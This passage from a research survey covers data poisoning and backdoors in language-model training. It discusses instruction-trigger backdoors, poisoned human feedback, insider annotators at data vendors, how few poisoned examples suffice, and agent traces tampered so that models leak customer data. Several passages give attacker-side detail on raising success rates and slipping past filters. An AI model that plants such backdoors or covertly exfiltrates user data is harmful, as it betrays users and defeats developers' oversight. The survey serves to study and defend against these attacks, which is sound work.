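In crowdsourced collections, contributors often write the instruction for a task ("Is this review positive?") separately from the examples that go with it. *Instructions as Backdoors* describes an attacker who rewrites the instruction on as few as 1% of the training examples, without changing the texts or labels. The rewritten instruction then acts as a trigger that makes the trained model give the attacker's chosen answer regardless of the text.

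The researchers tried this on four classification datasets. Their strongest method had an attack success rate of 99.3% for film reviews, 94.5% for hate speech, 88.5% for emotions in tweets and 99.1% for sorting questions by type. The abstract's "over 90%" is correct for the average, 95.4%, but not for the tweets. The best attack that altered the texts themselves averaged 46.0%. The researchers suspect that instructions influence instruction-tuned models more than the text that follows does.

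The backdoor also carried over to 15 datasets that the attacker had not tampered with. Further training on one of the other three original datasets left the attack success rate between 74% and 100%.

A version of Llama 2 that had already been through preference training was harder to poison. For hate speech, the attack success rate was 45.6%, compared with 83.3% for the base model. But this model was poisoned after preference training, whereas developers usually do preference training after supervised fine-tuning. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a backdoor planted during supervised fine-tuning would survive.

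In practice, the attacker would have trouble getting the trigger into the model's input. The trigger is in the instruction, and the company that runs a hate-speech filter writes that instruction. Someone who posts abuse controls only the text to be checked, which this attack doesn't alter. The trigger would probably have to come from a deployer who copied the tampered instruction from the public collection, which is possible but not something the attacker can count on. The researchers warn that their success rates don't represent the level of safety in production.

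### How open collections are built now

Both experiments date from a time when researchers built instruction data mostly by converting existing academic datasets and might train a capable open model on little else. Academic collections and volunteers supplied only a minor part of the Tülu 3 mixture from late 2024, and language models wrote most of the rest. An attacker who wants to influence such a mixture could gain more by tampering with a model's outputs than by joining a volunteer project.

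Timing is a further obstacle. A released dataset is a finished file, and nobody can add to it by volunteering today. The attacker would have needed to contribute while the project was still collecting, or would have to start a new dataset good enough for others to want. (Replacing the published file is a different attack, on the hub or on the account that holds it.)

Developers have shifted from reviewing individual examples to reviewing whole datasets. The Tülu 3 researchers chose datasets by their effect on the model's skills and test scores, which doesn't require anyone to read the examples. At one minute each, reading all 939,344 examples would take a full-time employee nearly eight years. The poisoned data that Wan and colleagues used would probably pass such a selection, since the models trained on it scored as well as clean ones on ordinary inputs.

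It is unclear how much effect a hundred examples could have in a mixture of this size. They would make up about 0.01% of Tülu 3, compared with 2% in the sentiment experiment. The next section covers whether the count or the share matters more.

### Poisoned preferences

An annotator who compares answers has less control than one who writes them, because a model writes both answers and the annotator only picks one.

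Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested whether a dishonest annotator could install a backdoor. The backdoor's trigger would work like a password, making the model comply with any harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Safety annotators routinely write harmful requests to teach the model to refuse them. The dishonest annotator adds the trigger to such requests and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. A filter for harmful requests won't catch this, because honest annotators write them too.

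The attack has to succeed twice, because reinforcement learning from human feedback has two stages. First, the reward model must learn to reverse its judgement when the trigger is present. If $r$ is the score it gives to an answer, $x$ the request and $t$ the trigger, the attacker wants

$$r(x, y_{\text{safe}}) > r(x, y_{\text{harmful}}) \quad \text{but} \quad r(x + t,\, y_{\text{safe}}) < r(x + t,\, y_{\text{harmful}})$$

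Then the language model must learn from this reward model to give harmful answers when it sees the trigger.

Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack on a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, using Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how often, with the trigger in the request, the smaller reward model still gave the higher score to the answer the human annotator had chosen. The last column is an illustration based on a workforce of 200 people who each do an equal share of the comparisons.

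| Share of comparisons poisoned | Comparisons | Accuracy with the trigger | Dishonest annotators out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.3% | 0 |
| 0.5% | 212 | 42.5% | 1 |
| 1% | about 425 | 42.3% | 2 |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 38.2% | 6 |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 30.4% | 8 |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 28.2% | 10 |
| 10% | 4,253 | 27.2% | 20 |

A clean reward model agrees with the human choice about 73% of the time. With the trigger, the poisoned model's accuracy falls to 27%, so its preferences are almost completely reversed. Poisoning by one annotator in 200 is enough to cause most of this drop and make the model prefer the wrong answer more often than the right one. Without the trigger, accuracy stays at about 74%, and an ordinary test shows nothing unusual.

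The final language model was much harder to corrupt than the reward model. Neither model size acquired the general backdoor until the attacker controlled about 5% of the comparisons. At 4%, the reward model was already close to fully reversed, so corrupting it isn't sufficient. The language model must also encounter the trigger often enough during reinforcement learning to learn that harmful answers earn a high reward, and the attacker can't supply those answers because the model generates them itself. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that the method tolerates some bad labels because honest annotators already disagree so much.

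A less ambitious attacker could use 3%, which was enough for a backdoor limited mainly to one harmful topic, or for a weaker general backdoor when the language model was trained on the data twice.

### What one annotator could do

Whether a single annotator can control 5% of the comparisons depends mostly on how the developer divides the work. If 20 people share the comparisons equally, each controls 5%, but if 200 people do, the attacker needs nine accomplices or ten accounts. At four minutes per comparison, 2,130 comparisons take only about 142 hours. One full-time worker could therefore carry out the attack on a small team, but probably not on a large one.

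In the Anthropic dataset, the same person wrote the request and ranked the answers. Rando and Tramèr point out that a developer could give these jobs to different people, which would make the attack harder still. If both jobs were assigned at random, a group that makes up 5% of the workforce would write and rank the same item only 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). To control 5% of the items, it would need to make up about 22% of the workforce. Honest colleagues would rank the group's other requests correctly, which would train the reward model to ignore the trigger.

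Rando and Tramèr say 5% may be impractical, and they obtained that figure under conditions that favoured the attacker. They assumed that nobody checked for adversarial labels and that the developer reused the annotators' requests for reinforcement learning. But they used existing comparisons, so their attacker couldn't tailor requests to the victim's model as a real annotator might.

The result also doesn't cover direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model. Much of the robustness in the experiment came from the second stage, in which the attacker had no control over the answers. Without that stage, the threshold could be well below 5%.

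### Buying examples from vendors

Large laboratories get much of their human-written data through vendors, which recruit contractors and manage their work. Contrary Research, an investor's research arm, describes the vendor Mercor as a platform that connects laboratories with experts who write SFT examples, give feedback for reinforcement learning and evaluate models. Mercor's clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*.

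This arrangement puts a company between the laboratory and the person who writes the example. It also links competing laboratories through a shared vendor. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor wants to add Chinese model developers to its clients. A dishonest contractor at such a vendor might work on several developers' models in turn, but would find it hard to target a particular developer. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* describes contractors who don't know whose model they are training.

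The number of examples one contractor can contribute depends on the type of work. Palazzolo, in *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers*, quotes a linguistics expert who helped train OpenAI's o3 and could think of three or four tasks a week that the model failed. At that pace, 100 tasks would take about six to eight months, whereas someone comparing pairs of answers could get through 100 in a day. Expert work is therefore a slow way to add poisoned examples, although each expert example may get more attention from the developer and be more likely to end up in training.

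### What happened at Scale AI

The most detailed public account of how a vendor checks its work concerns Scale AI. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises internal documents that the business magazine Inc. obtained about a programme Scale ran for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. Scale was supposed to recruit experts for the programme, but contributors submitted gibberish, false information and text they had generated with GPT.

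Clients could require contributors to have certain degrees, but a former manager who reviewed submissions told Inc. that nobody verified the degrees and that there were no background checks. Some contributors whom Scale had removed came back by using a VPN to hide their location. On one occasion, the manager's team received 800 spammers at once. Supervisors were told to run submissions through a tool that detects AI-written text. Scale disputed the story and said that it had safeguards to find and remove spam before anything reached a customer.

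casilli.fr's *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* adds a different kind of substitution. It cites a year-long investigation by the news organisation Africa Uncensored, which found that highly qualified recruits sat idle for months while others did the tasks for minimal pay. Mercor has had trouble with substituted work as well. It requires contractors to install time-tracking software, and a spokeswoman said that some had used AI to rate the outputs of AI models, as Futurism reports.

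These people wanted to be paid for as little work as possible, not to install a backdoor, and their submissions were bad enough for reviewers to notice. But the accounts show that a vendor may not know who its contributors are, and that removing one doesn't always keep that person out. An attacker would be harder to spot than a spammer, with every reason to submit good work apart from the tampered examples. Time-tracking software wouldn't help, because it measures whether someone is working, not what they intend.

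False identities are a known problem in remote hiring. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes accounts that the company banned for producing what looked like fraudulent applications for remote IT and software engineering jobs. The report is only indirect evidence that people attempt the same deception to get annotation work.

After Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, Google ended its work with the company. Days after the deal, OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). OpenAI had already been winding this work down, and Scale had supplied only a small fraction of its data. Buying from several vendors limits how much data any one of them can corrupt. But leaving a vendor doesn't remove the examples it already delivered, and a laboratory can find those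 only if it recorded each example's source.

### The Mercor breach: stolen or altered?

In March 2026, hackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source library that developers use to connect their applications to AI services. Mercor was one of the companies affected. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations.

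The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, a figure that Mercor has not confirmed. According to Biometric Update, the group posted samples of internal Slack messages, ticketing information and videos of contractors interacting with Mercor's AI systems. The breach may also have exposed clients' datasets. By late April, contractors had filed at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Mercor disputes the contractors' claims.

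Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, use the standard information security distinction between a breach of confidentiality, which lets someone read data they shouldn't see, and a breach of integrity, which lets someone change it. Every published account of the Mercor incident describes a breach of confidentiality. The "poisoned" library in the headlines was software containing ordinary malware, and nobody has reported a changed training example or a model with a backdoor.

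The intruders may still have changed some of the data. The malicious code was designed to collect login credentials, and an account that can read a dataset can sometimes edit it. A laboratory could check the files it had already received by comparing their hashes with ones it recorded before the breach. Anything the vendor delivered afterwards would need a different check, such as comparing each example with a copy the contractor had kept or signed.

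Stolen data can also make a later attack easier. An attacker targeting a particular laboratory can use its guidelines and finished examples to learn what an acceptable submission looks like. The breach also appears to have exposed identity documents, faces and voices, which might help an impostor pass as a contractor the vendor had already approved.

### Training on what users write

Paid annotators apply to join a vendor, but anyone can open a chatbot account and become a contributor if the developer trains on what its users do. Rando and Tramèr warn that preference data could become even harder to curate if developers automatically included feedback from millions of untrusted users.

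Outsiders have used this route before. *Instructions as Backdoors* cites data poisoning attacks on Gmail's spam filter and on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016. Neither case involved a hidden trigger in an instruction-tuned model. Rando and Tramèr's warning is about what might happen, as they tested a simulated annotator rather than the feedback system of a live product.

An attacker who rates a chatbot's answers as a user has fewer harmful answers to reward than the annotator in the experiment did. The experiment's answers came from a model without safety training, so there was usually a harmful one to choose. A deployed chatbot will mostly refuse harmful requests, so the attacker would first have to trick it into giving harmful answers, many thousands of times.

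The scale of a popular product could help or hinder an attacker, depending on whether the attack requires a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of examples. Suppose a developer collects 100 million rated conversations and trains on a random 1 million of them. If the attack requires 5% of the data, the attacker must produce about 5 million conversations, which would be difficult to hide. If 100 examples are enough, the attacker needs only about 10,000 conversations, which a modest number of automated accounts could produce. Limiting how many conversations the developer takes from each account would make the attack harder in both cases.

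Users also supply requests without rating anything. Wan and colleagues note that InstructGPT's training used prompts that customers had typed into OpenAI's online interface. A contractor or another model writes the response to such a prompt, so an attacker controls only the text that might contain a trigger. Wan and colleagues' experiment with correct labels shows that this can be enough for an attack. If a user submits many passages that praise a company and asks for the sentiment of each, an honest annotator will answer "positive" every time, and the model may come to associate the company's name with that answer.

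However, an attacker can use this method to teach a model only responses that an honest person would write. The attacker might make the model too favorable to a particular company, but an honest annotator won't write a response that sends a customer's files to a stranger.

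## How many poisoned examples are enough

Until 2025, researchers usually described poisoning attacks by the share of the training data that the attacker controlled. If an attack needs a fixed share, a large dataset is hard to poison. One percent of the Tülu 3 mixture is about 9,400 examples, and 1% of Olmo 3's SFT data is 21,000. But a large dataset offers hardly any protection if the attack needs only a fixed number of examples, such as 100. In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published the main evidence that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share.

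### 250 documents in pretraining

Souly and colleagues began by pretraining models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Each dataset also included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They also trained the two smaller models with half and double the clean data, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

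The attack worked at every model size tested with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 means visibly degraded text, and the successful attacks caused rises of more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the share fell about 22-fold without weakening the attack.

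The figure of 250 doesn't carry over to fine-tuning. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, far longer than most instruction examples, and producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour to learn. There is also evidence that pretraining poison can fade before release. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested poison rates of 0.01% and 0.0005% and found that the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after full post-training.

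### Fine-tuning Llama and GPT-3.5

For their main fine-tuning experiment, Souly and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta that already refuses most harmful requests. They wanted it to keep refusing unless the request contained the trigger.

Each dataset combined three kinds of example. Most were harmless requests with ordinary answers. The poisoned examples were harmful requests that contained the trigger and received harmful answers. For every poisoned example, the researchers also added a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. A dataset of 10,000 examples with 100 poisoned ones would have 100 refusals and 9,800 harmless examples. The refusals train the model not to answer harmful requests that lack the trigger. A real attacker could omit them and rely on the victim to add them, since many developers, including those of Tülu 3, add refusals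 of their own.

The researchers shuffled the examples, trained for a single pass and ran each setting five times. They varied the total from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and found that this hundredfold increase had very little effect on the attack success rate (ASR). They then had a program search for a simple formula that fitted the results:

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Here $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the poison count. As $\beta$ grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero, and the ASR approaches 86% whatever the value of $n$. The formula gives these values:

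| Poisoned examples | 1,000 examples in total | 10,000 in total | 100,000 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 86% | 85% |

Most of the rise in attack success rate comes between 10 and 30 poisoned examples. To reach a 50% success rate, an attacker needs about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 (1.7%) and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000 (0.02%). More clean data protects slightly when the attacker has only just enough examples, which is why the paper's title calls the number "near-constant".

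Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service, and it needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn the same backdoor. They could not establish why, because OpenAI doesn't publish how the service trains its models. They then tried a different backdoor, which made the model answer English questions in German. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

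These formulas show the shape of the curve better than they predict exact thresholds. The published formula for the German backdoor has a constant rounded to 0.9 and puts the 80% mark at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, well below what the researchers measured. They warn that other formulas could fit equally well and that small changes to the data could produce a different formula.

### Order and learning rate

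Shuffling the training examples, which is normal practice, helped the attacker. When all the poisoned examples came first, the clean examples that followed mostly erased the backdoor. When the poisoned examples came last, 100 were enough to implant it but 20 were not.

Surprisingly, 20 poisoned examples failed to install a backdoor when placed at the end of training, though the same number could do so at the beginning. The clean examples in between may change the weights in a way that makes the backdoor harder to learn. Poisoned examples at the end also failed if the learning rate shrank to almost nothing during training, as it does in many fine-tuning runs. An attacker who contributes to a public dataset rarely controls the order of the training examples, but the most likely order is also the most effective for the attack.

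The learning rate had a bigger effect than the amount of clean data. For the German backdoor in a dataset of 1,000 examples, lowering OpenAI's learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% attack success rate from 20 to 90. An attacker usually can't see the victim's settings, so they would be wise to supply several times the minimum.

Near the threshold, chance also affects whether a backdoor works. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports 30 training runs with between 15 and 24 poisoned examples. The average ASR rose from 31% at 15 examples to 94% at 24. At 22 examples, some random selections produced an effective backdoor and others did not. A finding that 20 examples are enough may therefore depend on which 20 the researchers drew.

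### How far the result reaches

Several other experiments support the view that a backdoor needs a fixed number of poisoned examples, regardless of dataset size. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found a threshold of about 50 for a different backdoor, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) used 100 poisoned examples to make models reveal their training data, and the share that came out nearly word for word stayed between 6.0% and 7.5% as the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples.

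The number depends on the behaviour. Wan and colleagues needed about 100 correctly labelled examples, while *SilentCall* (2026) found that about 1,000 were needed to make an agent issue a hidden tool call. There too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues tested only gibberish, language switching and compliance with harmful requests, and they leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

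Real mixtures are also larger and more varied than those in these experiments. Tülu 3 has about nine times as many examples as the largest fine-tuning set that Souly and colleagues used, and Olmo 3 has about 21 times as many. If the formula for Llama held at 2.1 million examples, an attacker would need about 22 poisoned examples for an ASR of 50%. The exact figure is unreliable, but the attack would become impractical only if clean data gave far more protection at this scale than it did between 1,000 and 100,000 examples.

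The fine-tuned models also performed too poorly for a company to want to sell them. On a set of easy science questions, the original Llama scored 95%, a model fine-tuned with 100 poisoned examples scored 75%, and one fine-tuned without poison scored only 50%, so the poison did not cause the drop. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the drop to their training data, which contained no multiple-choice questions. Still, a model this degraded would probably fail its tests for reasons unrelated to the backdoor, and only another experiment could show how many poisoned examples a more careful fine-tuning run would tolerate.

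The most important gap is how feasible it is for an attacker to get poisoned examples into fine-tuning data, which Souly and colleagues note is "less well studied". They placed the examples themselves, so their result shows only how few an attacker needs.

### Ten examples in a thousand

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) mounted successful attacks with even fewer poisoned examples. They fine-tuned 12 open-weight models, with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 ordinary examples from 20 tasks and 10 poisoned examples from another task. In the main experiment, that task was writing a poem from a title. The poisoned responses mentioned something the attacker chose, such as a particular country, and the attack succeeded if the trained model did the same in new poems. The task itself acted as the trigger, so the attack needed no secret phrase. On other tasks, the inserted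 content appeared in fewer than 0.5% of responses on average.

The researchers tried 16 versions of the attack on each of 12 models. The most effective version for each model had an attack success rate above 70% on all but Mistral-7B, where it reached 57.1%. The rate was highest on Qwen-3-8B, at 91.5%.

These figures come from the best of 16 versions of the attack on the easiest of the three main tasks. The average over all 16 versions was 38.8% on that task, and 22.0% and 12.3% on the other two. Tasks that left the model less freedom, such as writing a story around given facts, were harder to poison. But a competent attacker would do better than these averages, because some choices helped consistently. For example, mentioning the country five times in each poisoned response always worked better than mentioning it once, and roughly doubled the ASR.

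Ten examples were enough here, although the formula for Llama gives an ASR of only 19% for 10 in 1,000. One likely reason is that Souly and colleagues trained for one pass over the data, whereas Sun and colleagues trained for six, so each of their models processed poisoned examples 60 times in total. The behaviour is also easier to teach, since no developer has trained a model to avoid mentioning Guatemala.

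The training method also made a large difference. The average ASR was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% when the researchers updated all the weights (full fine-tuning). They suggest that full fine-tuning spreads the effect of the poison too thinly. But the LoRA runs also used a learning rate ten times as high, and Souly and colleagues found that higher learning rates make poisoning easier. The comparison can't separate these two explanations, so it doesn't justify switching to full fine-tuning as a defence without further evidence.

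*PoisonForge* offers little evidence on whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters more, because nearly all its experiments used 10 poisoned examples in about 1,000. In a small test on one model, doubling the number to 20 raised the ASR in seven of eight versions, in one case from 4.8% to 28.6%. The share also doubled, so the test doesn't separate the two effects.

### Do larger models learn poison faster?

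Larger models generally learn more from each example, so they might need fewer poisoned examples. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful. Because the dataset size was the same for every model, differences within a series should come mainly from model size.

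The poisoned examples were of three kinds: answers to harmful requests, politically slanted answers about Joe Biden, and a backdoor that made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave a later year. A language model then scored the trained models' responses from 0 to 1. After five passes over the data, larger models had learned more of all three behaviours. The trend was statistically significant for the harmful answers and the political slant, but not for the backdoor (p = 0.129).

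The estimated effects were modest. If the regression uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a model ten times as large would score about 0.15 higher on harmful answers and about 0.06 higher on the backdoor. In Google's Gemma-2 series, larger models seemed to learn less from the poisoned data. When Bowen and colleagues left that series out, the trend for the backdoor also became significant. This is weak support for the trend because they excluded Gemma-2 after seeing that it didn't fit.

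Sun and colleagues found no significant relationship between model size and attack success rate. The pretraining experiments can't establish whether size matters, because the larger models were also trained on more clean data. Perhaps larger models learn from poisoned examples faster, but the extra clean data cancelled this out.

The choice of backdoor behaviour may matter more than model size. Most of the OpenAI models that Bowen and colleagues tested did not learn to write insecure code when triggered, though GPT-4o mini learned to do so to a moderate degree from 100 poisoned examples in 5,000. Yet Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German with 50 to 90 poisoned examples. A fine-tuner can't count on a larger model to resist poison, but the evidence that larger models are easier to backdoor is still only suggestive.

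### When clean data strengthens the poison

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which clean data strengthens a backdoor. Both sides of the debate about count and rate assume that clean data weakens a backdoor or leaves it roughly unchanged.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 requests for the name of a bird. Each request contained the same first name, and each response was a bird name that had gone out of use since the 19th century. Earlier work had shown that training on such responses can make a model answer unrelated questions as if it lived in that century. With only the 600 examples, the model did this in 8.1% of responses to prompts containing the first name. When the researchers added 20,000 requests that contained other first names and were answered with modern bird names, the figure rose to 71.9%. It stayed low for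 prompts with other names.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. Let $a$ be the part of the behaviour that the model attributes to the task (naming birds) and $b$ the part that it attributes to the trigger (the first name). Task and trigger always occur together in the poisoned examples, so these examples fix only the sum:

$$a + b \approx 1$$

Training then tends to assign most of the effect to the task, and the trigger does little when it appears in an unrelated question. The clean examples contain the task without the trigger and don't show the behaviour, so they push $a$ towards 0, and $b$ has to be close to 1. The model therefore learns to associate the behaviour with the trigger rather than the task.

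The refusals in Souly and colleagues' datasets provided a similar contrast, since the poisoned and refused requests differed only in the trigger. Datasets with more poisoned examples also had more refusals. The model could learn much less about the trigger from the rest of the data, which was mostly harmless, and this may be why adding more of it changed so little.

The effect has limits. Clarke and colleagues used hundreds or thousands of poisoned examples, mostly on models with 4 billion or 8 billion parameters. Clean examples strengthened the backdoor most when they closely resembled the poisoned ones, and unrelated instruction data weakened it. A broad mixture such as Tülu 3 would probably weaken most backdoors slightly. A company that fine-tunes on thousands of similar customer-service conversations is closer to the experiment's conditions. If that company first tests a suspicious dataset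 by training a model on it alone, it may see nothing wrong and then create the backdoor by adding its own clean data.

### How sampling and filtering change the count

Suppose 250 poisoned examples sit in one source of a mixture of one million, a poison rate of 0.025%. A fine-tuner who can't train on everything takes a random 10%, which leaves 25 poisoned examples on average. A filter then removes half of the remaining examples, regardless of which are poisoned, and the expected count drops to 12.5. The last column applies the formula for Llama. Its first row is an extrapolation, because the largest dataset in the experiment had 100,000 examples.

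| Stage | Total examples | Expected poison count | Poison rate | ASR from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 1,000,000 | 250 | 0.025% | 86% |
| After sampling 10% | 100,000 | 25 | 0.025% | 66% |
| After the filter removes half | 50,000 | 12.5 | 0.025% | 17% |

The backdoor goes from working nearly as well as it can to failing most of the time, but the poison rate is the same in every row and so doesn't reflect this improvement. Sampling down to 25 poisoned examples lowers the attack success rate (ASR) relatively little, because 25 is still enough for the backdoor to work. The filter removes only another 12 or 13 but lowers the ASR more, because the ASR falls steeply in this range.

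Dilution can't achieve this. By the same formula, adding 90,000 clean examples to a dataset of 10,000 that contains 25 poisoned ones lowers the ASR only from 70% to 66%. Removing half of the poisoned examples lowers it by about 50 percentage points.

The number of poisoned examples that survive both steps averages 12.5 but varies by chance. In about 95% of cases it would be between 6 and 19, and the formula gives an ASR of 1% for 6 and 46% for 19. An attacker can make up for the losses by starting with more poisoned examples. With 1,000 in the original source, about 50 would survive, and the ASR would be back at its ceiling.

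The attacker's results vary more when a fine-tuner selects whole sources. Suppose the million examples come from ten sources of equal size, one source holds all 250 poisoned examples, and the fine-tuner picks a source at random. The expected poison count is again 25, but the actual count is either 250 or zero, so the attacker has a 10% chance of a full-strength backdoor and otherwise gets nothing. Random sampling across all ten sources would give the attacker a moderately effective backdoor almost every time.

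In practice, fine-tuners choose sources for their quality, as the Tülu 3 team did. This gives an attacker a reason to make the other 99,750 examples in the source as useful as possible. If the source is good enough to be everyone's first choice, its chance of being chosen may be much higher than 10%, and the clean data from other sources will do little to weaken the backdoor.

The share of a dataset that a filter removes is a poor measure of the protection it gives, because filters don't remove examples at random. A filter that discards short, clumsy or repetitive responses will miss poisoned examples that an attacker has written with care. If it halves the sample of 100,000 by removing only clean examples, all 25 poisoned ones remain, the poison rate doubles to 0.05%, and the attack success rate stays at about 67%. A filter that caught and removed 90% of the poisoned examples would leave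 two or three, too few to install the backdoor, even if it removed almost nothing else.

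## Data generated by other models and agents

If a few hundred poisoned examples are enough, an attacker's main problem is getting them into somebody's training set. One way is to take a job as an annotator. Another is to influence the output of models, which now write much of the data used to train other models. A model's output depends on the text in its context, and outsiders may have written some of that text.

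### Why fine-tuners train on model outputs

A teacher model writes examples faster and more cheaply than people do, which helps explain why paid annotators supplied only 1% of the Tülu 3 mixture.

With agents there is a practical reason as well. Anyone who wanted to write an agent trace by hand would have to set down every click or tool call in the exact format the model uses. A teacher produces a trace just by attempting the task while a program records it. Boisvert and colleagues, a team from the software company ServiceNow and the Montreal research institute Mila, write a trace as

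$$\tau = \{(o_1, a_1), \dots, (o_T, a_T)\}$$

where $o_i$ is what the agent observes at step $i$, such as a web page or the result of a tool call, and $a_i$ is what it does next. The model in training, called the student, learns to predict the teacher's actions from the observations. In simplified form, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) looks for the weights $\theta$ that achieve

$$\max_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \log \pi_{\theta}(a_i \mid o_i)$$

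As in other SFT, the training loss covers only the outputs, which here are the teacher's actions. So an outsider who edits a web page has little effect on the student unless the edit changes what the teacher does.

Small models gain a lot from training on agent traces. Boisvert and colleagues used τ-Bench, a test in which an agent handles customers' requests for a simulated shop. A large model, Qwen-2.5-72B, played the agent and GPT-4o played the customer. They attempted each of 500 tasks ten times, and the researchers kept the successful attempts, about 4,000 traces, without needing any human demonstrations. After training on these, Qwen-2.5-7B solved 41.7% of a separate set of shop tasks, up from 22.6%, and the 3-billion-parameter version went from 9.0% to 36.8%. A company that wants a small, cheap agent therefore has good reason to collect traces or use someone else's.

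### Traces with a changed action

One attacker in the study supplies traces directly, as a vendor or through a public dataset. They take a normal trace, add the trigger to one observation and change what the agent does next. In the shop traces, the trigger was a harmless-looking notice in a customer's record. After reading it, the agent sent the customer's details to an outside server and then carried on with the request. In the web traces, the trigger was in a part of the page invisible to people, and the agent sent out a description of what its user wanted.

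In *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, Boisvert, Puri and Drouin illustrate the result with the example of a product manager who asks his company's agent to draft a counterproposal from confidential financial figures. During its research, the agent opens a blog post containing the trigger. The agent then sends the manager's whole prompt to the attacker and delivers the draft he asked for, so he has no reason to suspect anything.

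The table shows the results for the shop agent, with the attack success rate (ASR) counting the tasks in which it leaked the data.

| Tampered traces | Tasks solved, 3B model | ASR, 3B model | Tasks solved, 7B model | ASR, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 9.0% | – | 22.6% | – |
| None | 36.8% | – | 41.7% | – |
| 5% | 33.0% | 47.0% | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| 25% | 34.5% | 99.7% | 36.5% | 100% |
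| 50% | 29.6% | 100% | 39.1% | 100% |

At a poison rate of 5%, or about 200 traces, the backdoor worked almost every time in the larger model and about half the time in the smaller one. This agrees with the suggestive evidence that larger models learn poison faster, though two models are too few to confirm it. The lowest rate that Boisvert and colleagues highlight is 2%, with an attack success rate above 80%. In a set of 4,000 traces, that would be 80 poisoned ones, far fewer than the roughly 1,000 that *SilentCall* needed for a hidden tool call.

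The shop models learned the backdoor through full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights. So a fine-tuner can't rely on full fine-tuning to keep a backdoor out, even though it resulted in a low attack success rate in *PoisonForge* with only 10 poisoned examples.

Boisvert and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor learned from shop traces would work in an airline's booking system. When 5% of the shop traces were tampered with, the attack success rate (ASR) on airline tasks was 82.1% in the 7B model and 1.0% in the 3B model. Tampering with half the traces raised the 3B model's ASR to 54.6%. An attacker may therefore not need to know what the victim's agent will do, if the model is large enough to generalise. However, both models solved fewer than one in five airline tasks, so neither was good enough for an airline to use.

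Boisvert and colleagues argue that improved performance hides the attack, since the poisoned models solve more tasks than the model did before fine-tuning, and a developer might prefer them for it. Clean traces improved the 7B model by 19 points, while tampered traces, at a poison rate of 5%, improved it by 13. Each figure has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the difference could be chance. A fine-tuner who has bought a poisoned dataset wouldn't see the difference anyway, because they have no clean copy to compare it with. The poison therefore does too little harm for an ordinary test to reveal, but these results don't suggest that it makes a model better.

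Someone who read the traces might have noticed the tampering. In one example the researchers print, a customer identifies herself by email, and the record that comes back belongs to a man with a different name and address. A careful attacker would avoid such slips, but a reader could still find the unexplained transfer of customer data. People may not read the traces, though, because a trace can run to thousands of tokens, and much of a web trace is a text outline of every button and link on the page.

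### Misleading the teacher

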